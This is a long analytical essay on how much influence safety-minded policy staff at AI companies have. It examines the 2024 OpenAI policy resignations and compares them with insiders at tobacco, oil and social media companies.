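Suppose 400 researchers persuade OpenAI to support the audit bill. The sponsor's aide then asks whether a developer may choose its own auditor, what the auditor may see, and who reads the report. Few of the researchers will have an opinion before the committee meets on Thursday, but a policy analyst will need one, and the answers could decide whether the audit ever finds anything. By persuading the company to support the bill, the researchers have made the analyst's work more important and harder for outsiders to notice.

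The petition's signatories left the same kind of work unfinished. They wanted tools for pacing AI but didn't say which agency should build them, how one country would check another, or what would trigger a slowdown. Some of the petition's language may have come from someone with policy experience. Korbak and colleagues credit their co-author Jasmine Wang with coining "pacing". Wang interned on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019 and later led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

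Policy staff also hear about bills first. OpenAI's researchers seem to have objected to the Illinois liability shield only after the company had backed it. If company rules allowed it, a policy analyst could have shown the draft to a few senior researchers a month earlier, which might have stopped OpenAI from endorsing the bill. Most bills will never attract that much attention from researchers, and the policy team may be the only part of the company that reads them.

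An analyst can also use that knowledge to calm researchers down, as Samin says Anthropic's policy team did over SB 1047. The analyst's explanation may be true, but researchers busy training models have little time to check it. They are more likely to accept it and go back to work if the analyst is known to care about safety.

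## The OpenAI policy and governance resignations of 2024

At least six people left OpenAI's policy and governance work between April and the end of 2024, including several of the policy employees best known for caring about safety. All of them commented publicly on leaving. Most wrote little about lobbying, but two complained about limits on what OpenAI's researchers could publish.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Work there |
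|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance research and forecasting, from 2022 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | April 2024 | Policy and legal roles, for over four years |
| Gretchen Krueger | May 14, 2024 | Policy research |
| Miles Brundage | October 25, 2024 | Policy research, then advice to executives and the board, for over six years |
| Richard Ngo | November 2024 | Governance research, reporting to Brundage; at OpenAI from 2021 |
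| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | Safety rules for outside developers, then policy research, for almost three and a half years |

The most famous resignation that year was that of Jan Leike, a technical researcher who co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping control of AI systems much smarter than people. According to Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), Leike complained that the team was short of computing power and that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. His complaint is good evidence about research budgets but poor evidence about the policy team. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), about 16 remained that August. This figure is also poor evidence about the policy team, because the leavers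 Goldman listed were mostly technical.

### Three departures in the spring

In *Daniel Kokotajlo*, an online profile, Kokotajlo says he quit because he lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He was predicting the company's future conduct, not accusing it of having already released something dangerous. Two years later, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he had also wanted to speak more freely about the industry.

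Kokotajlo also told Goldman that his doubts began before the crisis over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Three board members who focused on AGI safety then lost their seats, which he said "sort of sealed the deal." He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. If so, the company's political work was shaping its research. Tom Cunningham made a similar claim about OpenAI's economists a year later.

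Kokotajlo did not claim to know why everyone else had left, and he said nobody had coordinated the departures. He felt he had "probably made a positive difference" at OpenAI and regretted only that he hadn't left sooner. The company replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

O'Keefe said the least. He wrote that he was still pursuing safe and beneficial AGI "but now in an independent role", according to Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe*. Reporters often include him in lists of safety staff who left OpenAI, but he made no allegations. Someone happy with the company could have written the same sentence.

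Krueger resigned a few hours before she heard that Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were leaving. In the posts that Business Insider quoted, she said she had decided independently and shared their concerns. She also wanted better decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement, and more attention to AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. She warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them, so she presumably didn't want readers to treat these concerns as competing with worries about catastrophe. Those posts don't describe a particular incident or mention OpenAI's position on any law.

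### Miles Brundage's explanation

Brundage gave the fullest explanation in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He joined as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research, and left as senior adviser for AGI readiness. He defined readiness as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially.

Brundage credited his teams with starting OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them. He also credited them with publishing research on regulating advanced AI and governing access to computing power. The first two achievements changed what the company did, and the practices have lasted. Leading AI companies still published such test results and used outside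 red teams in January 2026, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Brundage did not claim to have changed OpenAI's position on a bill, and he didn't mention the company's letter against SB 1047, written two months before he left.

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and said he couldn't rank them. The first was that he lacked the time and freedom to do the research he thought important. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people examined its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but "for me the constraints have become too much". Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported this as a complaint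 that the limits had become increasingly restrictive. Brundage's words could mean either that the rules had tightened or that he simply wanted to publish more. He did not allege that OpenAI had suppressed a finding about danger.

His second reason was independence. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation whose people he worked with every day, and he was sure some bias had crept into his analysis. He also thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from people with a financial stake in the industry. He wrote that when someone at an AI company warns that the technology is advancing quickly, listeners often dismiss the warning as hype.

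Brundage thus thought that working at OpenAI had reduced his credibility. Reduced credibility, like owning shares, limits both the cover that staff can give and the good they can do. But listeners may not discount everything staff say equally. A senator could dismiss an OpenAI employee's warning as marketing and still accept the same employee's technical objection to a clause in a bill.

The third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to fix, and he expected that outside the company he could do more to help the rest of the world prepare.

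Brundage drew the most attention for saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the rest of the world isn't either. He added that OpenAI's leaders wouldn't find this controversial. He was describing October 2024. Whether the company would be ready in time depended on its safety culture, on regulation and on how hard the technical problems turned out to be. Still, he thought the gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

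OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Miles Brundage left. The economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined other teams. Brundage helped transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam. He didn't say whether OpenAI had decided to close the team before he resigned, so the closure may have been a cause of his departure or a result of it.

Meyer suggested that losing the economists could have finally prompted Brundage to leave. His job had once covered safety testing methods and AI governance at home and abroad, but it had shrunk to preparing for superhuman AI. OpenAI had also hired people with far more political experience, including Chris Lehane. These changes would fit a company that wanted its policy work to win political fights, though early employees at fast-growing companies often lose responsibilities to senior recruits. Brundage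 didn't reply to Meyer's questions, and he called the job he was leaving "essentially my dream job".

He still encouraged people to work at OpenAI, especially on safety and security. He thought policy research was more often better done outside the company, but that OpenAI needed some people inside "pushing for good policy stances". In a farewell message, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* published in full, he told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns, and that they had an obligation to speak up. A junior analyst may find this less reassuring because it came from a senior adviser whose managers had promoted him repeatedly.

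### Two more departures from Brundage's circle

Richard Ngo, who reported to Brundage, resigned about three weeks later. Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team* reported that he told colleagues there was "no single main driver" for his decision, but that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world. He thought OpenAI was on track to build AGI and had found it much harder than he expected to help make AGI go well. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that he also said he had really enjoyed his time there. He said he was following Brundage out, but he didn't blame anyone in particular.

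Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to set up safety policies for outside developers building products on its models. She later worked closely with Brundage on policy research. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* describes her as a former leader of the Policy Frontiers team. Her subjects included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems could be sentient.

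In her farewell message, Campbell linked her resignation to Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team. She wrote that she no longer saw a place at OpenAI for her kind of work, and that some of the changes over roughly the past year had unsettled her. She also urged colleagues to consider that the company's approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. But she didn't say that anyone had censored her, and she praised OpenAI for having supported "neglected, slightly weird" research.

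### Failure, changed conditions or better work elsewhere

The best evidence that these people failed to influence OpenAI is its opposition to SB 1047. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's letter opposing the bill was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, companies would test for the long-term dangers of AGI and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template. By August 2024 OpenAI was opposing a bill that would have made such commitments binding. Brundage, Ngo and Campbell still worked there at the time, and Brundage's work included advising the board on regulation. Either they objected and were overruled, they didn't object, or nobody consulted them.

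Obsolete quotes a social media user who drew a blunter conclusion. The user reasoned that Brundage would surely have more to say about AI policy in future, so if he had finished advising OpenAI's executives, he must have seen that they weren't listening. That could be true, but an adviser can also stop because the remaining problems lie outside the company, which is the explanation Brundage gave.

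The accounts of Kokotajlo, Ngo and Campbell better fit a different explanation, that employees could have influence until conditions changed. Kokotajlo identified the change as the board crisis of November 2023. Ngo, writing a year later, placed it in the previous twelve months, and Campbell in roughly the same period. Their accounts aren't independent, because colleagues on a small team talk to each other. But if they are right, an employee's influence depends heavily on who sits on the board and which executives tolerate dissent, and both can change within days.

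O'Keefe's sentence and most of Brundage's post suggest that they left because outside work had become more valuable. By then OpenAI was hiring experienced political staff, and Brundage thought the public debate had too few people independent of the industry. The explanations also overlap. Campbell wanted to pursue OpenAI's mission from outside partly because her work no longer had a place at the company.

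Some of them would probably have left anyway. Obsolete checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage co-wrote and found that only five of the 29 authors who had been at OpenAI were still there in October 2024. Obsolete points out that five years is a long time at a start-up. OpenAI had also more than doubled its staff in the previous year, to about 1,700.

Part of the 2022 plan came about after these people had left. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* now supports state efforts to align their laws around California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The risk reports that SB 53 requires resemble the voluntary ones Brundage's team helped normalize. Their work inside OpenAI may therefore have provided the model for this requirement, as planned, but it didn't create the pressure to enact it, since OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025.

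### The silence of those who stayed

Resignation statements are a biased sample of what happens to policy staff. Suppose 14 of the 20 policy researchers at a hypothetical company win at least one worthwhile argument a year and stay, while the other six keep losing and leave. If the six publish their reasons and the 14 say nothing, every public account describes failure, although most of the team succeeded. Resignation statements could also understate failure if some of the 14 are as frustrated as those who left but need the salary.

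A resignation prompts people to ask for an explanation, but nobody expects one from an employee who stays. Those who stay also have good reasons for silence. An analyst can't easily say publicly that she stopped the company from opposing the audit bill, because she would embarrass her managers, reveal a confidential discussion, and lose some of the trust that let her win. Achiam took on some of Brundage's projects and may have thought he could achieve more with them than Brundage had.

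Those who leave also choose their words carefully. Brundage thanked Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, among many others, for comments on drafts of his post. Nothing suggests that either removed a criticism, but someone who shows the chief executive a draft has probably already left out the harshest criticisms. Obsolete suggests another motive for restraint. A damning letter puts pressure on the company, but it also discourages careful people from applying, which is a loss if the leadership can still be persuaded. The evidence that Brundage reasoned this way is indirect. He wrote that culture matters especially at AI companies because regulation leaves so many decisions to their employees.

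Brundage later criticized OpenAI more harshly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* has a headline that would not have fit his farewell post. He may have held back in October 2024 or changed his mind as he watched the company from outside.

The exit agreements explain less of Brundage, Ngo and Campbell's restraint than one might expect. OpenAI dropped its standard non-disparagement clause in May, so they were freer to criticise the company than Kokotajlo had been in April. They were still gentler than he was. They may have worried about losing friends, future access to OpenAI's models or the chance to sell their shares. They may also have had milder complaints.

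Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat every resignation as a protest. In an online discussion of these departures, one former employee wrote that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but the company's safety policies were not. News reports tend to describe both reasons as "safety concerns", but they need different remedies, since better safety policies would not have kept an employee who had stopped believing what the executives said.

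### What they did next

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that follows the development of superhuman AI to two different endings. They presented it as a forecast, not a recommendation. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In Senate testimony on September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028.

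Forecasting was also part of his job at OpenAI, but he wrote mainly for colleagues there. Leaving gave him a far larger audience, although it is hard to trace any law to his work, and Newsom vetoed the one bill he publicly fought for in 2024. The clearest change he helped bring about was at OpenAI, which dropped its exit terms after his refusal to sign them became public, and he could refuse those terms only by leaving.

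O'Keefe's work has changed the least. He is managing director of research at the Institute for Law & AI and leads a team there on new legal questions, according to LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*. In November 2026 he published a commentary arguing that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. His earlier papers, listed in GovAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*, dealt with regulating the most advanced models and governing computing power. He was an influential policy researcher at OpenAI and has remained one since leaving, which suggests that his influence didn't depend on the company's name.

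Brundage offers the best comparison because he has worked on the same problem both inside and outside OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies. He told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules". By then, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

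AVERI launched with a long paper that sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already commission, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. AVERI plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become an auditing firm. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage proposes a body to check the quality of AI audits, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. He also suggests legal protection for auditors whose findings a company dislikes.

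An OpenAI employee would have struggled to campaign for much of this. Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed the weaknesses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (April 2026). Brundage also sits on the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act (CNAS, *Dr. Miles Brundage*).

Illinois enacted its audit requirement three months after the interview, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reported. The idea was already circulating in SB 1047 and in New York, and Brundage had proposed third-party auditing in an earlier paper, so the timing is weak evidence that AVERI influenced the law. AVERI may have more influence on how the audits work. Before they begin, somebody has to decide what an auditor may see and what counts as passing. AVERI staff helped write a first standard, which Brundage considers only a "bronze" one.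 They may also struggle to keep up, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Brundage is still not entirely independent of the industry. AVERI lists no AI developer among its funders and says no donor provides most of its money, but some of its donors are current or former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies have offered it free use of their models. It also needs companies to cooperate with its pilot audits, and Kahn notes that the few people qualified to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

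People also move in the other direction. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, was advising AVERI when it launched. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he announced in June 2026 that he would join OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which would shape the company's policy on advanced AI and its internal governance. OpenAI was rebuilding part of what it had broken up twenty months earlier, this time under someone with White House experience. OpenAI had announced its support for the Illinois audits before it hired Ball, so that support can't be credited to his work there.

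## Reform from inside tobacco and oil companies

Tobacco and oil companies have left a fuller record than OpenAI, where outsiders can only guess how much Brundage and his colleagues changed. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents, and in 2015 journalists found Exxon's early memos on climate change. Both industries employed people who understood the harm their employer's products did, and a few of them tried to reduce it.

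### DeNoble and Mele at Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble had studied drug addiction in animals before Philip Morris hired him in 1980 to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a nicotine substitute that had the same rewarding effect on the brain but did less harm to the heart and blood vessels. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, his evidence for a US government lawsuit against the tobacco companies, he said he took the job because he thought he could help make the product safer.

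DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele gave rats two levers, one that sent nicotine into the rat's vein and one that did nothing. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more often, and kept pressing it for as long as nicotine was available. They were seeking nicotine's effects on the brain, because they stopped taking it when the researchers gave them a drug that blocks those effects, but not when they were given one that blocks nicotine's effects only in the rest of the body.

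This didn't prove that nicotine was addictive. Rats work harder for cocaine, and DeNoble told his managers that an animal's willingness to work for a drug is only one sign of addiction. Mele found another sign when rats needed increasing doses to produce the same effect. Mele and DeNoble also found that rats behaved normally when the nicotine stopped. According to DeNoble, that was the only study the company encouraged him to publish.

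In January 1983 Philip Morris gave DeNoble permission to publish the lever study, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it. In July, managers told him to withdraw it. DeNoble recalled that an executive in New York had asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Company lawyers spent about six months of 1983 copying the laboratory's records. That November the president of Philip Morris USA watched the rats and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive, and a lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

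On April 5, 1984, a manager praised the lab's work, then closed the lab and told DeNoble to kill the animals. The company said it did this because the research contradicted the industry's position in litigation. DeNoble had signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement, and Philip Morris refused his later request to publish. He and Mele presented some of the work at conferences in 1986 anyway, until a company lawyer threatened action. DeNoble then withdrew the lever study a second time, and no journal had published it when he testified. Experts told Deseret News in 1994 that it would have been the first and best study of its kind. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results.

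The laboratory's work could also have made cigarettes worse. DeNoble and Mele found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, were more rewarding together than their separate effects would predict. Executives discussed using the best ratio of the two in a new product for South America. DeNoble didn't know whether the company ever did.

### Wigand at Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand worked in the health care industry before moving to tobacco. In 1989 he became head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette maker, with a salary of $300,000 and a staff of 243 (Brenner 1996, *The Man Who Knew Too Much*). He hoped to develop a less harmful cigarette, though he told an interviewer on the Focus 580 radio program (*The Tobacco Industry and the Safety of Tobacco Use*) that no tobacco product is safe.

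Wigand hired a physicist and a toxicologist because the laboratory had neither. About nine months after he arrived, scientists from the parent company's tobacco businesses met in Vancouver to discuss health and a possible nicotine substitute. The minutes were roughly 15 pages long, but Brown & Williamson kept a three-page version. Wigand testified that a company lawyer had deleted the rest, while the lawyer testified that the chief executive had assigned the revision to Wigand.

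Wigand came to believe that the company had cancelled the safer cigarette. He said Thomas Sandefur, then its president, told him that pursuing one would expose the company to legal trouble over all its other products. Brown & Williamson called this false. In 1992 Wigand read a government report that coumarin, a flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco, caused tumours in rats and mice. He wanted to remove it at once, but by his account Sandefur objected that this would hurt sales.

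Brown & Williamson fired him in March 1993. It said he had been untruthful and had abused colleagues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. The company later sued him for breach of contract, and he reluctantly signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. He still met secretly with the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in November 1995 he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. He said Sandefur had lied to Congress about whether nicotine was addictive. The company's lawyers responded mainly by attacking his character.

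### What lawsuits achieved that the scientists could not

DeNoble and Wigand changed very little while they were employees. DeNoble's laboratory found one promising nicotine substitute, but the company chose not to develop it. Brown & Williamson eventually stopped using coumarin, but its lawyer didn't say when or why. Wigand's complaint may have helped, or the company may have feared publicity.

Their work had much more effect once outsiders could use it. In March 1994 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, told a House subcommittee about DeNoble's lever study. Three weeks later, the heads of the tobacco companies told the same subcommittee that smokers were not addicts and reluctantly agreed to hand over their animal research, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. DeNoble testified on April 28. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls Wigand's testimony for the states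 the most important evidence from within the industry. Documents mattered too. A paralegal had taken thousands of pages from a Louisville law firm, and Wigand learned from them about research his company had never shown him.

Philip Morris conceded in October 1997 that cigarette smoking was addictive "under some definitions", according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The next year the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had committed fraud, suppressed research and destroyed documents. But she found that the government had failed to prove they deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. The ruling therefore did not settle whether DeNoble and Wigand were right about why their projects ended.

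The judge ordered the companies to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. The companies appealed for years, and the advertisements ran only in 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association, *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*), 35 years after DeNoble finished his paper.

Supporters of taking company jobs can reasonably point out that neither man could have testified without working in the industry. But both had hoped to change the product, and they became useful to the public mostly by breaking with their employers. Someone who joins an AI company intending to win arguments quietly would be relying on a different kind of influence.

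### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

Philip Morris and other companies fought FDA regulation to the Supreme Court, which ruled in March 2000 that Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco. By then Philip Morris had already decided to ask for regulation. In June 2009 President Obama signed a law that gave the FDA this power. This is the closest case in an older industry to an AI company endorsing a safety bill, and Philip Morris's own documents show much of its reasoning.

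*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) analysed about 3,000 of those documents, mostly from 2000 and 2001. Publicly, Philip Morris said it wanted predictable rules. It had tested possible explanations on 12 focus groups, which found commercial motives more believable than moral ones. Privately, Steve Parrish, the head of corporate affairs, told the board that regulation would help Philip Morris become a normal, legitimate corporation again. Its bad reputation was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale.

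Philip Morris had evidence that supporting FDA regulation would improve its image. In its own poll, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50% to 35% when they learned of its support. Its research also found that 63% of the public thought such regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF (2005). Philip Morris could therefore hope to gain credibility from the regulator, as critics say AI companies do from their safety staff. Executives also considered some regulation inevitable and expected a milder law from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

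Philip Morris set conditions for its support. It opposed any standard that would eliminate nicotine or make cigarettes taste bad. It wanted warnings to cover a quarter of the pack and have no pictures, and it wanted to keep describing some cigarettes as "light". One of its main demands, which it left out of its public proposal, was to keep a federal law that blocked some claims for damages in state courts. When a senator's staff drafted a repeal of that law, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist said the company would "do everything in our power to kill this bill". The company also tried to hide its support for two other bills so that it wouldn't seem to be dictating to Congress.

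Philip Morris's main American rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the legislation. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) reports that a lobbyist for one competitor had earlier called Philip Morris's positions "nuts". The rivals had a good commercial reason to object, because limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to take customers from the market leader. One doctor who had long studied tobacco suggested renaming an earlier version of the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act".

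That earlier version let the FDA regulate what went into cigarettes, but only Congress could ban them or remove all their nicotine. It exempted menthol from a ban on flavourings and stopped the FDA from raising the minimum age for buying cigarettes above 18. The 2009 law kept these limits but also banned the word "light" and required graphic warnings, both of which Philip Morris had resisted. Barker quotes congressional analysts who described the earlier bill as an attempt to balance the company's interests against those of leading anti-tobacco groups. That description seems to fit the final law too.

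Weiss (2024) explains in *The Regulatory Capture of FDA Tobacco Policy* that the law created a Center for Tobacco Products within the FDA and let it review new products that might reduce harm to smokers who switch. Lindblom (2021) found that 12 years after the law passed, the FDA had still not put any major substantive rule into effect. The courts struck down its first graphic warnings, and it issued a second version in 2020 only after a court order. That version was also challenged in court. A company can evidently benefit from a reputation for supporting a law long before the law changes much.

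Philip Morris's support may still have done some good. The Senate had failed to pass a stricter bill in 1998, so without a compromise there might have been no law at all. According to Reason's *Philip Morris, Hero of the Anti-Smoking Movement*, the columnist Joe Nocera credited Parrish, along with Kessler and the anti-smoking campaigner Matthew Myers, with producing "a demonstrably good thing". The article complained that Nocera hadn't answered critics who thought the law would protect Philip Morris's market share.

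Parrish's job was roughly that of a head of policy at an AI company. In the documents McDaniel and Malone describe, he aimed to restore the company's standing rather than prevent deaths. If the law has saved lives, he advanced safety without being safety-motivated. An outsider who read only the company's public proposal would have missed both the demand about lawsuits and the polling. Anyone judging Anthropic's support for SB 53 can likewise see only what is public, because no lawsuit has opened the company's files on it.

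### Exxon's climate research

Exxon's scientists had more freedom to publish than DeNoble did. Their climate research appeared in scientific journals as well as in internal reports, but the company's public statements contradicted it.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the known projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C, about the same as academic and government scientists were predicting.

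Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when researchers would first be able to detect human-caused warming, according to a conference summary by Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023). In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran said that the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainties, criticised climate models and "feigned ignorance" about when warming would become measurable. ExxonMobil says its critics have accused it falsely.

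The accurate projections make it hard to argue that Exxon's public doubts came from its own research, though they don't prove that every executive believed them. The study is less informative about reform from inside, because it doesn't cover whether any of the scientists tried to change the company's lobbying. It suggests that letting researchers publish isn't enough. An AI company could regularly publish alarming findings about its models while its lobbyists told senators that the risks were too uncertain to regulate.

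### The departures from Shell

By 2020 Shell's leaders publicly accepted that the company had to change, and the argument inside the company was about how fast. Axios' *The rocky path into a lower carbon world* (2020) reported that Shell had promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and had invested in renewable energy and electric-car charging, but planned to remain a very large producer of oil and gas.

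That December the Financial Times reported that several clean-energy executives had left Shell within a few weeks (*Shell executives quit amid discord over green push*, copy at OGV Energy). They included Marc van Gerven, who ran solar, storage and onshore wind; Eric Bradley, who worked on distributed energy; and Katherine Dixon, a leader in the energy transition strategy team. Dorine Bosman, the vice-president for offshore wind, was about to leave too. Four people familiar with the matter said some executives wanted Shell to move away from oil faster, while top management preferred to stay close to its current path. Shell was due to announce its new strategy in February.

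The newspaper's sources said the dispute had influenced at least some of the departures, but not necessarily all. Dixon said she had moved to the International Energy Agency because she wanted to work on public policy and because of the agency's potential to lead the energy transition. Van Gerven, Bradley and Bosman didn't comment. As with the OpenAI resignations, people may have left both because they were frustrated and because they had a good job elsewhere.

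These executives ran businesses with staff and budgets, so they had more power than a policy analyst. They still couldn't reform the company, because oil and gas earned most of its money. Ben van Beurden, Shell's chief executive, said his biggest regret would be leaving oil too early. Analysts expected competition to push Shell to change, since BP had just promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030, but BP later abandoned that target. This is a discouraging precedent for employees of AI companies who hope that one careful company will make its rivals more careful.

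Investors, unlike employees, could change who sat on the board. In the same month, a small investment group called Engine No. 1 proposed four new directors for ExxonMobil, and shareholders elected three of them the following May.

### How the cases compare with AI policy work

The table compares these cases with the position of safety-motivated policy staff at AI companies.

| People | Control over decisions | Proof of harm at the time | Freedom to publish | Safe form of the core product |
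|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeNoble and Mele | None over products | Strong for disease, weaker for addiction | Only with permission | None known |
| Wigand | Ran research, but could not change products alone | Strong | Very little | None known |
| Exxon's climate scientists | None over public statements | Good forecasts, little visible damage | Considerable | None for oil burned as fuel |
| Shell's clean-energy executives | Ran divisions, but not company strategy | Strong | Little: critics spoke anonymously | None for oil, but cleaner energy could replace it |
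| Policy staff at AI companies | Advise, but rarely decide | Weak for catastrophe, which has not happened | Varies, with company limits | Disputed |

None of the people worried about harm at these companies controlled the most important decisions. Policy staff at AI companies are in a similar position, but they may have stronger allies among researchers. OpenAI would find it much harder to lose several hundred researchers than Philip Morris found it to close DeNoble's laboratory and keep selling cigarettes.

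Better proof of harm made the tobacco companies' lawyers more cautious, because every finding could help a sick smoker win a lawsuit, but it didn't make the companies themselves more cautious. AI companies have less reason to hide the possibility of a catastrophe, since nobody can yet sue them over one. Their warnings are therefore somewhat less impressive, and the companies may become quieter once people have been badly hurt. The lack of proof that AI could cause a catastrophe also makes honest disagreement more likely. By the 1980s a tobacco executive had little excuse for doubting that smoking kills, but an AI executive can sincerely think that Carlsmith's estimate of the danger is far too high.

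The most important factor for policy work is probably whether the product has a safe form. A law that greatly reduces smoking must also reduce cigarette sales, so a tobacco company's policy staff could never win support for such a law without hurting the business. AI companies can earn a great deal from models that pose little risk of catastrophe, so their staff have more room to ask for rules. But an employee who argues against building much more powerful systems at all will face the same resistance Shell's executives did.

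### Where the analogy fails

Many people at AI companies took their jobs because they feared the technology. DeNoble and Wigand also hoped to reduce harm, but established companies had recruited them as scientists for technical projects. Anthropic's founders share the fear of AI, so a worried employee there should find it easier to get a hearing than Wigand did. Such employees can also give the company more cover than DeNoble gave Philip Morris, because his laboratory was at first so secret that he couldn't discuss its work with colleagues, and so it did nothing for the company's reputation.

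AI executives also acknowledge the danger in public, whereas William Campbell, the president of Philip Morris USA, told Congress in 1994 that smokers were not "drug users or addicts". An employee who raises the risk of catastrophe at Anthropic is repeating what the company has told legislators, while DeNoble's results threatened his employer's defence in court. But admitting a danger can also serve a company's interests. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that Philip Morris's leaders came to see advantages in conceding that smoking was addictive.

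The tobacco cases also depended on having decades to find documents, hear witnesses and win lawsuits, which was possible because smoking kills people gradually. Twelve years passed between DeNoble's paper and his testimony to Congress, and another 15 before the FDA gained its powers. Many safety-motivated employees at AI companies fear a catastrophe much sooner. If they are right, evidence that comes out only through a lawsuit afterwards will be too late to prevent it.

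## Integrity and policy staff at social media companies

The internal records of Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) became public much sooner than those of the tobacco companies. Some of the documents that employees leaked in 2021 described events of the previous winter. The leaked documents show a long argument between integrity staff and the policy team. Integrity staff were the engineers, researchers and product managers who tried to reduce misinformation, harassment and hate speech. The policy team wrote the rules on what users could post and also managed the company's relations with politicians. It more often obstructed safety work than advanced it.

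### Who could object to a safety change

Joel Kaplan, once deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, ran Facebook's policy organisation. In *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) described a review, which staff called "Eat Your Veggies", for every significant integrity change to the ranking of posts. Engineering managers and the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments all had to approve each change. When they disagreed, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided.

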